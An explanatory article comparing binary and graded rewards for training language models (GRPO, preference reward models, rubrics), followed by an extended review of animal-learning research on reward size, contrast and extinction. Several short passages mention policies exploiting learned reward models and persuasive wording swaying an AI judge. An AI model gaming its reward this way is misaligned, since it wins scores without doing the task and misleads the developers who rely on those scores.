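# Binary and graded reward signals: what each teaches a learning system

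## What are binary and graded rewards, and how do they train a model?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, each action gets a score called the reward, and a training procedure changes the system so that high-scoring actions become more common. Developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, use reinforcement learning after a model has learned to predict text.

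A binary reward has two possible values, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A graded reward has more than two, so it can rank one failure above another or one pass above another. Training relies on the reward to separate good attempts from bad ones, so the choice between binary and graded can affect what the model learns, though for some tasks it may make little difference. The model can't learn a real difference between two attempts from a reward that leaves it out, and training also teaches the model any misleading difference that the reward includes.

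### One coding task, scored two ways

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a programming exercise that makes a good running example. Given a grid of whole numbers, the program must replace each number with the product of all the others. It keeps only the remainder after dividing each product by 12345, to keep the answers small. Suppose a model writes eight programs for this exercise, and 25 tests run each program on inputs with known answers. The test counts below are made up.

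| Attempt | Tests passed | Binary reward | Graded reward | Binary reward minus group average | Graded reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| B | 25 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| C | 21 | 0 | 0.84 | −0.25 | +0.34 |
| D | 15 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| F | 4 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
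| H | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

The binary reward here is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, which is the conventional rule for code. The graded reward is the share of tests passed, often called the pass rate. Both come from the same 25 test runs, but the binary reward leaves out the number of tests passed.

A program can pass more tests than another and still be further from a correct solution. Attempt C's 84% comes from a real program that Li and colleagues examined. That program divides very large integers, so it runs out of time when an input is big enough, and passing the remaining tests would take a different algorithm. Another program for the same exercise was closer to correct but contained a logical error, and it passed fewer tests. A reward based on the pass rate would therefore favour the worse program. A binary reward would score the two the same, which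 is also wrong, but at least it wouldn't favour the worse one.

### From a score to a changed model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, and repeats. This process gives every possible answer a probability, so eight runs on the same prompt can produce eight different programs. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities.

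The usual adjustment is a policy-gradient update. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on training language models from human feedback, describes it as the product of two factors. The first is the direction in which to change the weights to make this particular attempt more likely. The second is a number for how good the attempt was. A positive number moves the weights in that direction, a negative number moves them the opposite way, and the further the number is from zero, the bigger the step. Over many attempts at many prompts, probability shifts from poor answers to good ones.

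The model becomes more likely to write programs like attempt A because it happened to write A once and A scored well. This update uses little information, and nothing in it corrects the program or identifies the faulty line.

Using the raw reward as the "how good" number works on average, but it is noisy. With the graded scores above, it would push up the probability of every attempt except G and H, including F, which failed 21 of its 25 tests. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected score on that prompt. The RLHF Book explains that a baseline that does not depend on the attempt reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the updates. The difference between the reward and the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better or worse than expected the attempt was. Training then makes attempts that score above the baseline more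 likely and those that score below it less likely.

The last two columns of the table show the result when the baseline is the group's average. For six of the eight attempts, the two rewards push in the same direction and differ only in strength. The exceptions are C and D, which binary scoring makes less likely and graded scoring makes more likely. Since C is the brute-force program, the graded reward here trains the model toward an approach that can never pass all the tests. If C had been a sound program with one careless mistake, the same push would have been useful.

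There are several ways to get a baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that early chat models made popular, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy itself, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs less computation. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, as in the table. It then divides the result by the spread of the group's scores. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model that made this style of training famous, used 16.

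GRPO compares each program's score with the others in its group, so the same program can get a positive advantage in a weak group and a negative one in a strong group. If all eight programs get the same score, each has an advantage of zero.

The standard version of GRPO also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference give to an answer, averaged over answers the policy writes. A multiple of this divergence is subtracted from the training objective. *DeepSeekMath* used a multiple of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so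 the penalty measured drift from a recent policy rather than from the original model.

Developers originally used the penalty to guard against flawed rewards, because a policy that changes enough may find text that scores well for bad reasons. Many now leave it out when a program can check the reward. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to use tools on mathematics problems, omits it, and so do Li and colleagues. If one team trains on binary rewards with no penalty and another trains on graded rewards with a strong penalty, the difference in their results may not come from the rewards.

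### How choices between two answers become a score

A test suite can't grade an explanation of the moon landing written for a six-year-old. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives two answers to that request. One opens with the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing, and the other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely. A reader can easily tell which is better for a child, but would find it hard to write a formula for why. Developers therefore collect choices between pairs of answers and train a model, called the reward model, to predict them. The score it gives an answer is a preference reward.

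Turning choices into scores takes a statistical assumption, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a judge preferring answer $i$ to answer $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring answer's chance is 73% with a lead of 1, 88% with a lead of 2 and 95% with a lead of 3. Each verdict is binary because the judge picks one answer or the other, but the resulting score is continuous because the rate at which people choose one answer over another is continuous.

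A pair may get only one vote, which is too few to measure the rate directly, so the reward model has to generalize across pairs. It is a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, by minimizing $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over the whole collection. If judges keep choosing short, plain answers to children's requests, the model learns to score such answers higher, including ones no judge saw.

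A model can also be the judge. For its helpfulness score, *DeepSeek-R1* used an earlier DeepSeek model to compare pairs of answers. It queried that model four times per pair, with the answers in random order, and averaged the judgments. It then dropped the pairs whose scores were too close, which left 66,000 pairs.

Bradley–Terry scores have no zero point. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the predicted choices, so a score of 3 means only "better than a 2", not "good". This suits GRPO, which subtracts the group average anyway, a connection *DeepSeekMath* makes. More importantly, the gap between two scores reflects how reliably judges would pick one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. An answer that only corrects a spelling mistake in another might win nearly every time and so score much higher, while a deeper but more debatable improvement would score only slightly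 higher.

Some developers ask judges how strongly they prefer the winning answer. According to the RLHF Book, the most common practice is then to keep only which answer won. Meta added a term for strength of preference to the formula for Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 because the team saw diminishing improvements from it after scaling.

### Rubrics, a middle case

A rubric is a checklist for one particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, working from reference answers. A second language model then judged whether an answer met each criterion, yes or no. With $c_j$ equal to 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ the weight of that criterion, the reward is

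$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Essential criteria had weight 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. So an answer that meets two essential criteria and one optional criterion, but misses one important criterion, scores 2.3 out of 3.0, or 0.77. Gunjal and colleagues point out that with a single criterion that a program can check, the formula becomes an ordinary pass-or-fail reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version with negative weights for undesirable properties, where an answer earns credit by avoiding them.

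Like the share of tests passed, this graded score adds up a set of binary verdicts. But here a language model gives each verdict, and persuasive wording can sway its verdict in ways that wouldn't affect a unit test.

Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10. This method did best overall. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, it did up to 31% better, in relative terms, than having the same judge rate answers without a rubric. Both rewards use the same 1-to-10 scale, so the gain came from giving the judge better instructions, not from having more values.

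### Granularity, frequency and source

That comparison is unusually clean, because most comparisons between rewards change several things at once. It helps to distinguish three of them: granularity (how many values the reward can take), frequency (how often it arrives during an attempt), and source (who or what issues it).

Frequency is the easiest to confuse with granularity, partly because writers use the terms inconsistently. The rewards described so far judge a finished answer. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a reward at the end of every reasoning step, from a model trained to assess steps. Step rewards can be binary, marking each step valid or invalid, and a single reward for a whole answer can be graded. Yet in one of Lambert's tables, the entries for "reward granularity" are "per-step" and "per-response", which describe frequency in the sense used here. The word "dense" is also ambiguous.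 It often means that rewards arrive frequently, but Li and colleagues call the pass rate dense because it takes many intermediate values. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which trains teams of language-model agents, also calls a pass-rate reward dense, and copies that one number to every turn of the team's work, which adds no information about which turn helped.

As for source, the main divide is between a checker and a learned judge. A checker is a program or fixed rule, such as a test suite or a comparison with a known answer, and a reward from a checker is a verifiable reward. (Some papers say "rule-based", which means the same thing, as the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes.) A learned judge is a trained model. Granularity and source can combine in any of four ways:

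| | From a checker | From a learned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | All tests pass, or not | Yes or no on a single criterion |
| Graded | Share of tests passed | Preference score, rubric score |

All four combinations occur. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a checker that awards partial credit in stages: 0.2 for code that parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, 0.6 if it also prints any output, and up to 0.4 more in proportion to the tests passed. A program that prints useless output therefore still earns more than half the maximum reward. For the opposite combination, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues) extracts yes-or-no principles from people's written feedback, such as whether the code is readable, and trains a reward model to decide whether an answer satisfies them.

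*DeepSeek-R1* mixes several kinds of reward in one training run. Rules check whether the answer is correct and whether it follows the required format. Another rule computes the share of words in the target language, which gives a graded score without a judge. Reward models score helpfulness and safety. The developers add the correctness and format rewards with equal weight. Because each is pass-or-fail, their sum has three possible values and is, strictly speaking, a graded reward, though almost everyone would describe this as training on binary rewards.

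The effect of binary versus graded rewards is hard to isolate because the two most popular kinds of reward also differ in their source. Verifiable rewards are usually binary and come from a checker, while preference rewards are graded and come from a learned judge. If a model trained on test results cheats less than one trained on preference scores, the cause might be the binary reward, or it might be that a test suite is harder to fool than a neural network. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies had exploited them during large-scale training, which is evidence about the source of a reward but little evidence about how many values it should have. A much better experiment is to score the same programs once by whether all tests pass and once by the share of tests passed, because only the granularity changes.

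### What the animal laboratory contributed

Much of the older evidence comes from operant conditioning, the study of how consequences shape voluntary behaviour. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist most responsible for the field, invented a chamber in which a rat might get a treat for pressing a lever after a light comes on. Harvard University's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models* describes how the rat learns over time to press the lever as soon as it sees the light.

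The rest of this section uses four terms from this research. A reinforcer is any consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, such as the treat. Its magnitude is its size, such as one food pellet or five. The schedule is the rule for which responses earn it, such as every press, every tenth press, or presses at random. Extinction is the decline of a learned behaviour once the reinforcer stops.

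In these terms, a binary reward is a pellet of fixed size or nothing, and a graded reward varies in size with the quality of the response. Neither is a schedule of reinforcement. If every correct program earns a 1, every correct response is reinforced, however rare correct programs are. Rewarding behaviour "only some of the time" means that the *same* response is sometimes rewarded and sometimes not.

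The idea of training language models with rewards comes only partly from animal psychology. The RLHF Book traces the term "reward" to operant conditioning, which Skinner studied in rats, and to Edward Thorndike's earlier law of effect, the principle that animals repeat what has worked out well for them. Engineers adopted the term "reinforcement" in the 1960s, but much of the mathematics came from optimal control, the theory of how best to steer machines and industrial processes. Harry Klopf renewed the focus on trial and error in the 1970s, and in 1988 Richard Sutton published a method that learns from changes in the *predicted* reward, without waiting for the final outcome. Krešo Josić, of the University of Houston, describes what looks like the same process in animals, in which some brain cells respond when the prediction of a reward suddenly rises and not when the reward itself arrives.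 The policy-gradient update also uses psychology's vocabulary. A 1992 version is called REINFORCE, and the term in it for the reward minus a baseline is called "offset reinforcement".

Still, the analogy has important limits. A rat works for food because it is hungry, and it slows down once it is full. A language model's reward is a number that sets the size and direction of a change in its weights. The model has no hunger and does not consume the reward. A rat can also compare today's pellet only with earlier ones, whereas GRPO compares eight attempts made from the same starting point, which no animal could provide.

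An animal keeps learning throughout its life, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Users who ignore or complain about one of the model's habits therefore don't extinguish it unless the developer trains the model again. Extinction would also have to work differently during training. A rat presses a lever less and less once the lever stops delivering food. But if all eight attempts at a prompt score 0 under GRPO, no attempt beats the average, and without a KL penalty the update is exactly zero, as Li and colleagues note, so the old behaviour remains. With a KL penalty, the model would drift back toward the behaviour of its reference model, whatever that was. For GRPO's rewards to remove a habit, some other behaviour has to appear among the attempts and score higher.

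## What do the size of a reward and changes in its size do to an animal?

For an animal, a graded reward is usually food given in different amounts, and psychologists have been varying the amount since the 1920s. Much of their work uses a runway, a straight alley with a start box at one end and food at the other. The experimenter times a hungry rat as it runs to the food. Rats generally run faster for more food, but a faster time can mean two things.

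An animal's speed of learning is measured by how many trials it needs before its performance levels off, and its vigour by how hard it works after that. A rat that reaches its top speed in 10 trials has learned faster than one that takes 40, but the second rat works with more vigour if its top speed is higher.

### Does a bigger reward speed up learning, or only running?

In the best-known experiment, from 1942, Leo Crespi had three groups of rats run down an alley for different amounts of food. One group got 256 pellets, about a full day's ration, and after twenty trials was running at slightly over one metre per second, according to a reference article from EBSCO. The group that got 16 pellets ran more slowly, and the group that got a single pellet was slowest.

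The usual interpretation is that reward size has little effect on learning but a large effect on vigour. The best evidence is that when Crespi then gave every group 16 pellets, the rats changed speed within a few trials. They had already run the same straight alley twenty times, so they almost certainly knew the way. They changed speed because they now expected a different amount of food at the end.

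It is less certain whether a bigger reward raises an animal's final speed. McCain (1970), in *Reward magnitude and instrumental responses*, trained 24 rats with one pellet per run, weighing either 500 or 45 milligrams. The large-pellet rats were clearly faster over the first four days, but by the end of 54 trials the two groups ran at about the same speed. In this experiment, reward size affected how soon the rats reached their top speed but had little effect on what that speed was, which is close to the opposite of the usual reading.

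*Magnitude of reward in selective learning* sets out the two positions. Under the "vigour" hypothesis, which the psychologist Kenneth Spence favoured, final speed depends on the size of the reward. Under the "habit" hypothesis, it depends on the amount of practice, so every group should end up equally fast with enough training. Most studies seemed to support the vigour hypothesis, but training ended too early to show where the speeds would settle. Spence himself thought Crespi's rats were still improving when their reward changed.

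Studies of other responses are also inconclusive. In a 1973 dissertation, Tortora had ten rats push panels for single pellets of five sizes, from 45 to 500 milligrams, and found no significant effect of size on how hard they pushed. The range of sizes may matter here, since a 500-milligram pellet is a large mouthful, whereas Crespi's largest reward was a day's food. The safe conclusion is that larger rewards often improve performance early in training, and that any lasting advantage depends on the task and on how much the rewards differ in size.

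### When the reward shrinks

The idea that animals expect particular rewards goes back to Edward Tolman, who argued in the 1920s that forming such expectations is part of learning. *Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments from Tolman's laboratory, both published in 1928, that tested this by surprising the animals. Tinklepaugh led monkeys to expect a banana but had them find a piece of lettuce, which monkeys will normally eat. They rejected the lettuce and even behaved aggressively toward the experimenter. Elliott switched rats from wet bran mash, which they liked very much, to sunflower seeds, which they liked less.

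Unlike Tinklepaugh's anecdote, Elliott's experiment included a control group that received sunflower seeds from the beginning. Dachowski and Brazier describe how, after the switch to seeds, the rats that had been getting bran mash ran the maze more slowly than these controls and made more errors.

The control group matters because a rat can slow down after a reward cut without showing successive negative contrast, so comparing it with its own earlier performance isn't enough. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that rats run at 100 centimetres per second for a large reward and 60 for a small one. After a cut from large to small, a rat might drop straight to 60, which requires only that it notice the current reward. It might slow from 100 to 60 over many trials, as an old habit weakens. Or it might fall to 40, below the rats that have only ever known the small reward, and then climb back to 60.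 Only this fall below the control group's speed is successive negative contrast.

Crespi's rats that were switched from 256 pellets to 16 ran more slowly than those that had received 16 all along. This difference can't appear on the first run toward the smaller reward, because the rat doesn't yet know the reward has been reduced. It was largest about four to six trials after the change.

The modern standard version measures drinking. A group of rats gets five minutes a day with a 32% sugar solution for ten days, then with a 4% solution for five days. A control group gets the 4% solution throughout. After the switch, the first group usually licks less than the controls do, an effect called contrast, and recovers over three to five days.

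Those few days do not completely erase the effect of the earlier reward. *Reward magnitude shifts*, a runway study, reports that rats moved from large to small rewards soon ran at the same speed as rats with no experience of large ones. But the two groups had learned different things, since the rats that had known the large reward before sped up faster when it came back. The study calls this effect "savings".

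Contrast also depends on how gradually the reward falls. Gonzalez, Gleitman and Bitterman (1962) reduced a large reward in small steps. The rats slowed down gradually and did not overshoot, though the total reduction was large. Repetition may also weaken the effect. When Capaldi and Lynch (1967) restored the original reward and then cut it again, the rats showed no contrast the second time.

### Where the effect fails

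Successive negative contrast is easy to produce in rats, but they don't always show it. Flaherty and Caprio (1976) cut the sugar solution at the end of a runway from 32% to 4%. The rats showed strong contrast in how much they licked but none in how fast they ran. Papini (2014), in *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates*, lists about ten other studies that failed to find contrast when rats ran or pressed a lever for sugar solutions, and describes this as one of the field's most puzzling results. Goldfish distinguish between larger and smaller rewards, but when a reward is reduced, they adjust their behavior slowly or not at all.

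Most recently, Daniel (2025), in *Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?*, reviewed the few published reports on mice and found most of them unconvincing. One group of researchers had compared the mice's drinking only with their own earlier drinking, never with that of a control group whose reward hadn't changed. The first report, from 2000, did find contrast, but the mice needed one to three hours with the bottle and the effect lasted a single trial.

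Daniel then ran the standard procedure on 64 mice, starting them on solutions between 2% and 32% and later reducing the stronger solutions to 4% or 2%. None of the reduced groups drank less than its controls, and on the third and fourth days after the cut they drank more. Daniel takes this as a sign that mice persist after a cut, perhaps because a small animal with high energy needs loses too much by abandoning a declining food source early.

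Another possible explanation is that Daniel's mice didn't much prefer the larger reward, so they may have had little reason to react when it shrank. Overall, they had drunk about as much of the weak solutions as of the strong ones before the change, and many mice in a pilot study wouldn't take to the 32% solution at all. The mice could tell the solutions apart, because they learned to drink the stronger ones a little faster. Still, the experiment is better evidence about sugar water as a reward for mice than about whether mice are capable of contrast.

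### When the reward grows

The opposite effect, positive contrast, occurs when an animal that moves from a small reward to a large one works harder than an animal that has always had the large one. Crespi reported this too, and called it "elation" and negative contrast "depression".

The evidence on increases in reward is weaker. Spence's complaint about short training applies fully here, because a rat that is still getting faster when its reward increases will keep getting faster anyway, and the experimenter may attribute the extra speed to the larger reward. Conversely, if the control rats are already running as fast as rats can, the rats given a larger reward cannot run faster than them, so a real effect could stay hidden.

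Longer training doesn't always make positive contrast disappear. In one runway experiment, rats ran 60 trials for a weak sugar reward before it increased, and all the undrugged groups then ran faster than rats that had received the larger reward throughout. Still, researchers have had more trouble reproducing positive contrast than negative contrast, so the evidence that a sudden gain delights a rat is much weaker than the evidence that a sudden loss disturbs one.

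### Two rewards side by side

Contrast doesn't require a permanent change in reward. In behavioural contrast, which George Reynolds made famous with experiments on pigeons in 1961, two situations alternate, each with its own signal. A pigeon pecks a key that is sometimes red and sometimes green, and at first pecking brings food equally often under both colours. When the experimenter makes food rarer under green, the pigeon pecks more under red, even though red still brings food as often as before. Making food more frequent under green tends to reduce pecking under red.

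Webber, Mankin and Cromwell (2016), in *Striatal Activity and Reward Relativity*, looked for something similar with reward size by recording from single neurons in the striatum, a brain region that takes part in valuing rewards. Ten rats learned that three tones meant one, two or four pellets. In some sessions every trial gave the same number of pellets, while other sessions mixed two amounts. The researchers compared trials with identical rewards across the two kinds of session, such as a two-pellet trial in a session where every trial gave two pellets and a two-pellet trial in a session where some trials gave four.

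Many neurons responded differently to the same number of pellets depending on the alternative, and the size of the reward on the previous trial strongly influenced their responses. The presence of a larger reward sometimes lowered the response to the smaller one, an effect called contrast, and sometimes raised it, which psychologists call induction. It is hard to know in advance which will happen.

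### When the reward stops

Reward size also affects extinction. After continuous reward, meaning food on every trial, rats that worked for large rewards often quit sooner than rats that worked for small ones. This surprised early theorists, because if each reward strengthens a habit, larger rewards should build a stronger habit that takes longer to fade. *Resistance to Extinction*, a university course text, credits the finding to Roberts and Amsel, among others, and adds that more rewarded trials can also speed up extinction.

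Partial reward, where the same response earns food on only some trials, can reverse the result. In a 1961 experiment, Allan Wagner trained rats on a random partial schedule for either 16 or 60 trials. The rats with larger rewards ran more vigorously and, according to McCain's summary, lasted longer in extinction. *Reward magnitude shifts* cites this experiment and a 1958 experiment by Stewart Hulse as evidence that rats keep showing the effect of their former reward size throughout extinction.

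A large reward can therefore make behaviour less or more persistent once rewards stop, depending on how often it came during training. Both effects seem limited to moderately trained animals. McCain gave 44 rats either a 500-milligram or a 45-milligram pellet on a random half of trials, and after extended training the two groups no longer differed in extinction. McCain's other experiments suggested that the difference also mostly disappears after 100 or more continuously rewarded trials.

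The effect also depends on which response is measured. Papini reports that rats show the usual effect after continuous reward when they respond for food pellets, but the reverse when experimenters measure how long they keep licking a spout that used to deliver sugar. In *Reinforcement history and the extinction of conditioned salivary response*, Wagner, Siegel and colleagues taught dogs to salivate at a signal for food, and larger portions led to more persistent salivation once the food stopped. The dogs did not have to do anything to get fed, which may be why they don't behave like rats in a runway.

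Papini also lists the finding that rats given an unpredictable mixture of large and small rewards take longer to quit than rats always given the small one. Every trial in the mixture gives some reward, so varying the size of a reward can produce persistence even if the reward never drops to zero.

### Frustration and its rivals

Abram Amsel explained much of this by frustration, an unpleasant emotional reaction to getting less than expected. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* (Riemer, Thompson and Burman, 2018) describes three steps in his theory. First, the disappointing reward causes frustration on the spot. The place and its signals then become reminders, so the animal begins to feel frustrated before it arrives, and holds back. Finally, if food sometimes follows this anticipatory frustration, the animal learns to tolerate it and keeps going. Amsel used this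 last step to explain why partial reward produces persistence.

The theory explains the results from continuous reward well. A rat that expects a large meal is more frustrated when the meal stops coming, so it quits sooner. In the theory's account, Crespi's rats ran more slowly than the controls because they were approaching a place where they had been disappointed.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from two runways joined end to end. The rat finds food at the end of the first alley and then runs the second for more. In one such experiment the first goal box normally held eight pellets, and on test trials it held fewer. With none, the rats ran the second alley about 26% faster than usual. With one, four or six pellets the increase was smaller, and it shrank steadily as the reward approached eight. All ten rats showed the same ordering. The reaction was itself graded by the size of the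 shortfall. (Tortora's panel-pushing rats are a counterexample, since pellet size made no significant difference to their frustration effect either.)

Frustration speeds rats up here but slows them down in Crespi's alley. According to the theory, this is because a disappointment energizes whatever the animal does next, while anticipating one makes it reluctant to approach. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory easier to fit to either result.

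E. J. Capaldi, who ran the repeated-cut experiment with Lynch, offered a competing explanation of contrast that doesn't rely on emotion. He treated contrast partly as a generalization effect. The rat learned to run under one set of conditions, including the memory of a large reward, and a change in those conditions weakens the response. *Performance to varied reward following continuous reward training in the runway* (Calef, Hopkins and colleagues, 1973) tested this kind of account by moving rats from a steady large reward to a mixture of large and small ones. If the memory of the last reward controls running, the rats should slow down after small rewards but not after large ones. They slowed down after both, which fits the frustration account better.

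Another competing theory, functional search, holds that an animal that finds less than expected stops eating and goes looking because the better food may have moved. Frustration theory, unlike functional search, predicts that the animal will avoid the place where it was disappointed, but studies of rats in a four-armed maze and of starlings with several feeding stations found no such avoidance. Riemer and colleagues tested 18 pet dogs with food hidden in four activity boards. After a switch to less attractive food, the dogs moved between boards more often than when they had received that food from the start, but they ate as much and were no slower to approach. The extra movement looks like searching, but the dogs had only two trials with the good food, so they may not have expected it strongly enough to be upset by its loss.

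Both theories could be partly right. Charles Flaherty proposed that an animal first detects the discrepancy and searches, and becomes stressed only when the search fails. This would explain why animals tend to search in short experiments and show what looks more like distress in longer ones.

### The same reward after different histories

In the second half of Crespi's experiment, every rat received 16 pellets. This was much less than before for one group, the same for another, and much more for the third. Because the current reward was the same for all the rats, its size alone could not predict which would run fastest.

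This makes a graded reward harder to use on an animal than it appears. A trainer might pay four pellets for good work and one for fair work, intending the single pellet as mild encouragement. To an animal that has come to expect four, one pellet may act as a discouragement, and its fair work may become worse than that of an animal that has never had more than one. A binary reward can disappoint as well, whenever a response that has always paid off suddenly earns nothing. But its pass is always the best available outcome, whereas a middling graded reward can be good news or bad news depending on what came before. (The baselines that training algorithms subtract also make a score relative, though by arithmetic and not through disappointment.)

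The runway experiments can't show whether grading teaches better, because in nearly all of them the amount of food didn't depend on how well the animal performed. One of Crespi's rats found 16 pellets at the end of the alley whether it ran fast or slowly. It could learn what to expect from the alley, but the number of pellets carried no information about how to run.

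## Why can behaviour rewarded only sometimes last longer?

A trainer can reward every correct response (a continuous schedule) or only some of them (a partial schedule).

Partial schedules usually depend on either the number of responses or the time elapsed. A ratio schedule rewards an animal after a number of responses, so a pigeon might get grain for every tenth peck (a fixed ratio) or for every tenth peck on average (a variable ratio, as on a slot machine). An interval schedule rewards the first peck after a certain time, such as a minute, and earlier pecks go unrewarded. That time can be fixed or vary around an average. Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, note that animals respond faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules that give rewards equally often. This makes sense, since faster pecking brings the next reward sooner on a ratio schedule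 but hardly helps on an interval schedule.

Many experiments are simpler. The animal gets separate trials, and food follows on a set share of them, such as a random half.

### The effect and why it is a puzzle

In 1939 the psychologist Lloyd Humphreys taught people to blink at a signal by following it with a puff of air. The puff followed every signal for some people and a random half of the signals for others. Once the puffs stopped, the second group kept blinking at the signal for longer. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect and have since found it in many species.

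*Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect* (Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell, 2024) reports an experiment with a typical design. Four pigeons learned to peck a white circle on a screen while a coloured rectangle was showing. Pecking brought grain on every trial with one colour and on about a quarter of trials with another. Each bird had 12 daily sessions with 25 trials per colour. Then the grain stopped for both colours, and over six days pecking declined faster for the colour that had always brought grain.

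This is odd, because a simple theory of learning gives the opposite result. Let $V$ be the strength of a response, and let each trial move it a tenth of the way toward the reward $R$, which is 1 for food and 0 for nothing:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + 0.1\,(R - V)$$

$V$ climbs to 1 if food comes on every trial and hovers around 0.5 if it comes half the time. Once the food stops, $R$ is always 0 and $V$ falls by 10% per trial. Suppose the animal quits when $V$ drops below 0.2. That takes 16 trials starting from 1, but only 9 starting from 0.5. Choosing another learning rate or a lower threshold doesn't reverse this order, because the weaker habit always starts closer to the threshold.

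So either partial reward has an effect that $V$ doesn't capture, or when the behaviour stops depends on more than the strength of the habit. Psychologists have tried both explanations.

### Noticing that the reward has stopped

The first trial without food is new to an animal that has always found food, but familiar to one that has often failed to find it. In the 1940s Mowrer and Jones proposed that extinction depends partly on telling the period with rewards from the period without them, an idea that *Resistance to Extinction* calls discrimination theory. A closely related idea, generalization decrement, is that a response weakens when the situation no longer resembles the one in which the animal learned it. Rewards are part of the situation, so their disappearance changes it more after continuous reward than after partial reward. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* reports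 that even a simulated learner, which used the time since its last reward to judge which situation it was in, showed the partial-reward effect.

In Charles Gallistel and John Gibbon's quantitative account, an animal gives up after missing a certain number of expected rewards. In a simple version, it stops once its run of failures would have had only about a 1% chance under the old schedule. If $p$ is the old chance of reward on each attempt, a run of $n$ failures has probability $(1-p)^n$.

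| Old chance of reward | Failures in a row until the run is about 1% likely | Rewards the animal would have expected by then |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 7 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 16 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 44 | 4.4 |

An animal that used this rule would quit after two failures if reward had come 90% of the time, but after about 16 if it had come 25% of the time. As reward becomes rarer, the number of expected rewards missed before quitting levels off at between four and five, so halving the chance of reward roughly doubles the number of trials before the animal quits. Gallistel (2012) treats this inverse relation as an established experimental fact and argues that evolution should have produced a nearly optimal mechanism for detecting changes in the chance of reward. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, also see the effect as an evolved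 strategy for surviving in unpredictable environments.

Experiments that separate the chance of reward per trial from the rate of reward per minute reveal a weakness in this account. A 10-second tone that brings food a third of the time and a 30-second tone that always brings food deliver the same amount of food per minute of tone. If animals only track how much food is overdue, both tones should lose their effect equally fast once the food stops. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb, in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, concluded from such a comparison that unrewarded trials matter and the reward rate does not. The result in the title of *Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect* (2022) points the same way, since a memory of unrewarded trials could fade during a delay.

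Experiments with mice gave a different result. Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, trained mice with signals that lasted 10 seconds on average and brought sugar half the time, or lasted 20 seconds and always brought it. Once the sugar stopped, responses to the two kinds of signal declined about equally. The mice could still tell the signals apart, since they checked the food tray more when a signal that had always brought sugar ended without it. But the evidence for equal extinction is modest, because the data from the main extinction experiment favoured "no difference" by only a little over two to one.

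### What an unrewarded trial might teach

According to Amsel's frustration theory, behaviour rewarded only sometimes lasts longer because the animal has learned to tolerate disappointment. When the food stops, every rat is frustrated on every trial, but only the partially rewarded rats have learned that food can follow frustration.

Capaldi's sequential theory works the same way, but with a memory in place of an emotion. The rat remembers that the last trial went unrewarded, and if the next one brings food, that memory becomes a signal for food. The order of trials therefore matters. If all the unrewarded trials came at the end of training, the rat could not learn that food follows failure. Long runs of unrewarded trials that end in food should make rats especially persistent, and Justin Harris reported in 2023 that rats trained with long unrewarded sequences did persist for longer.

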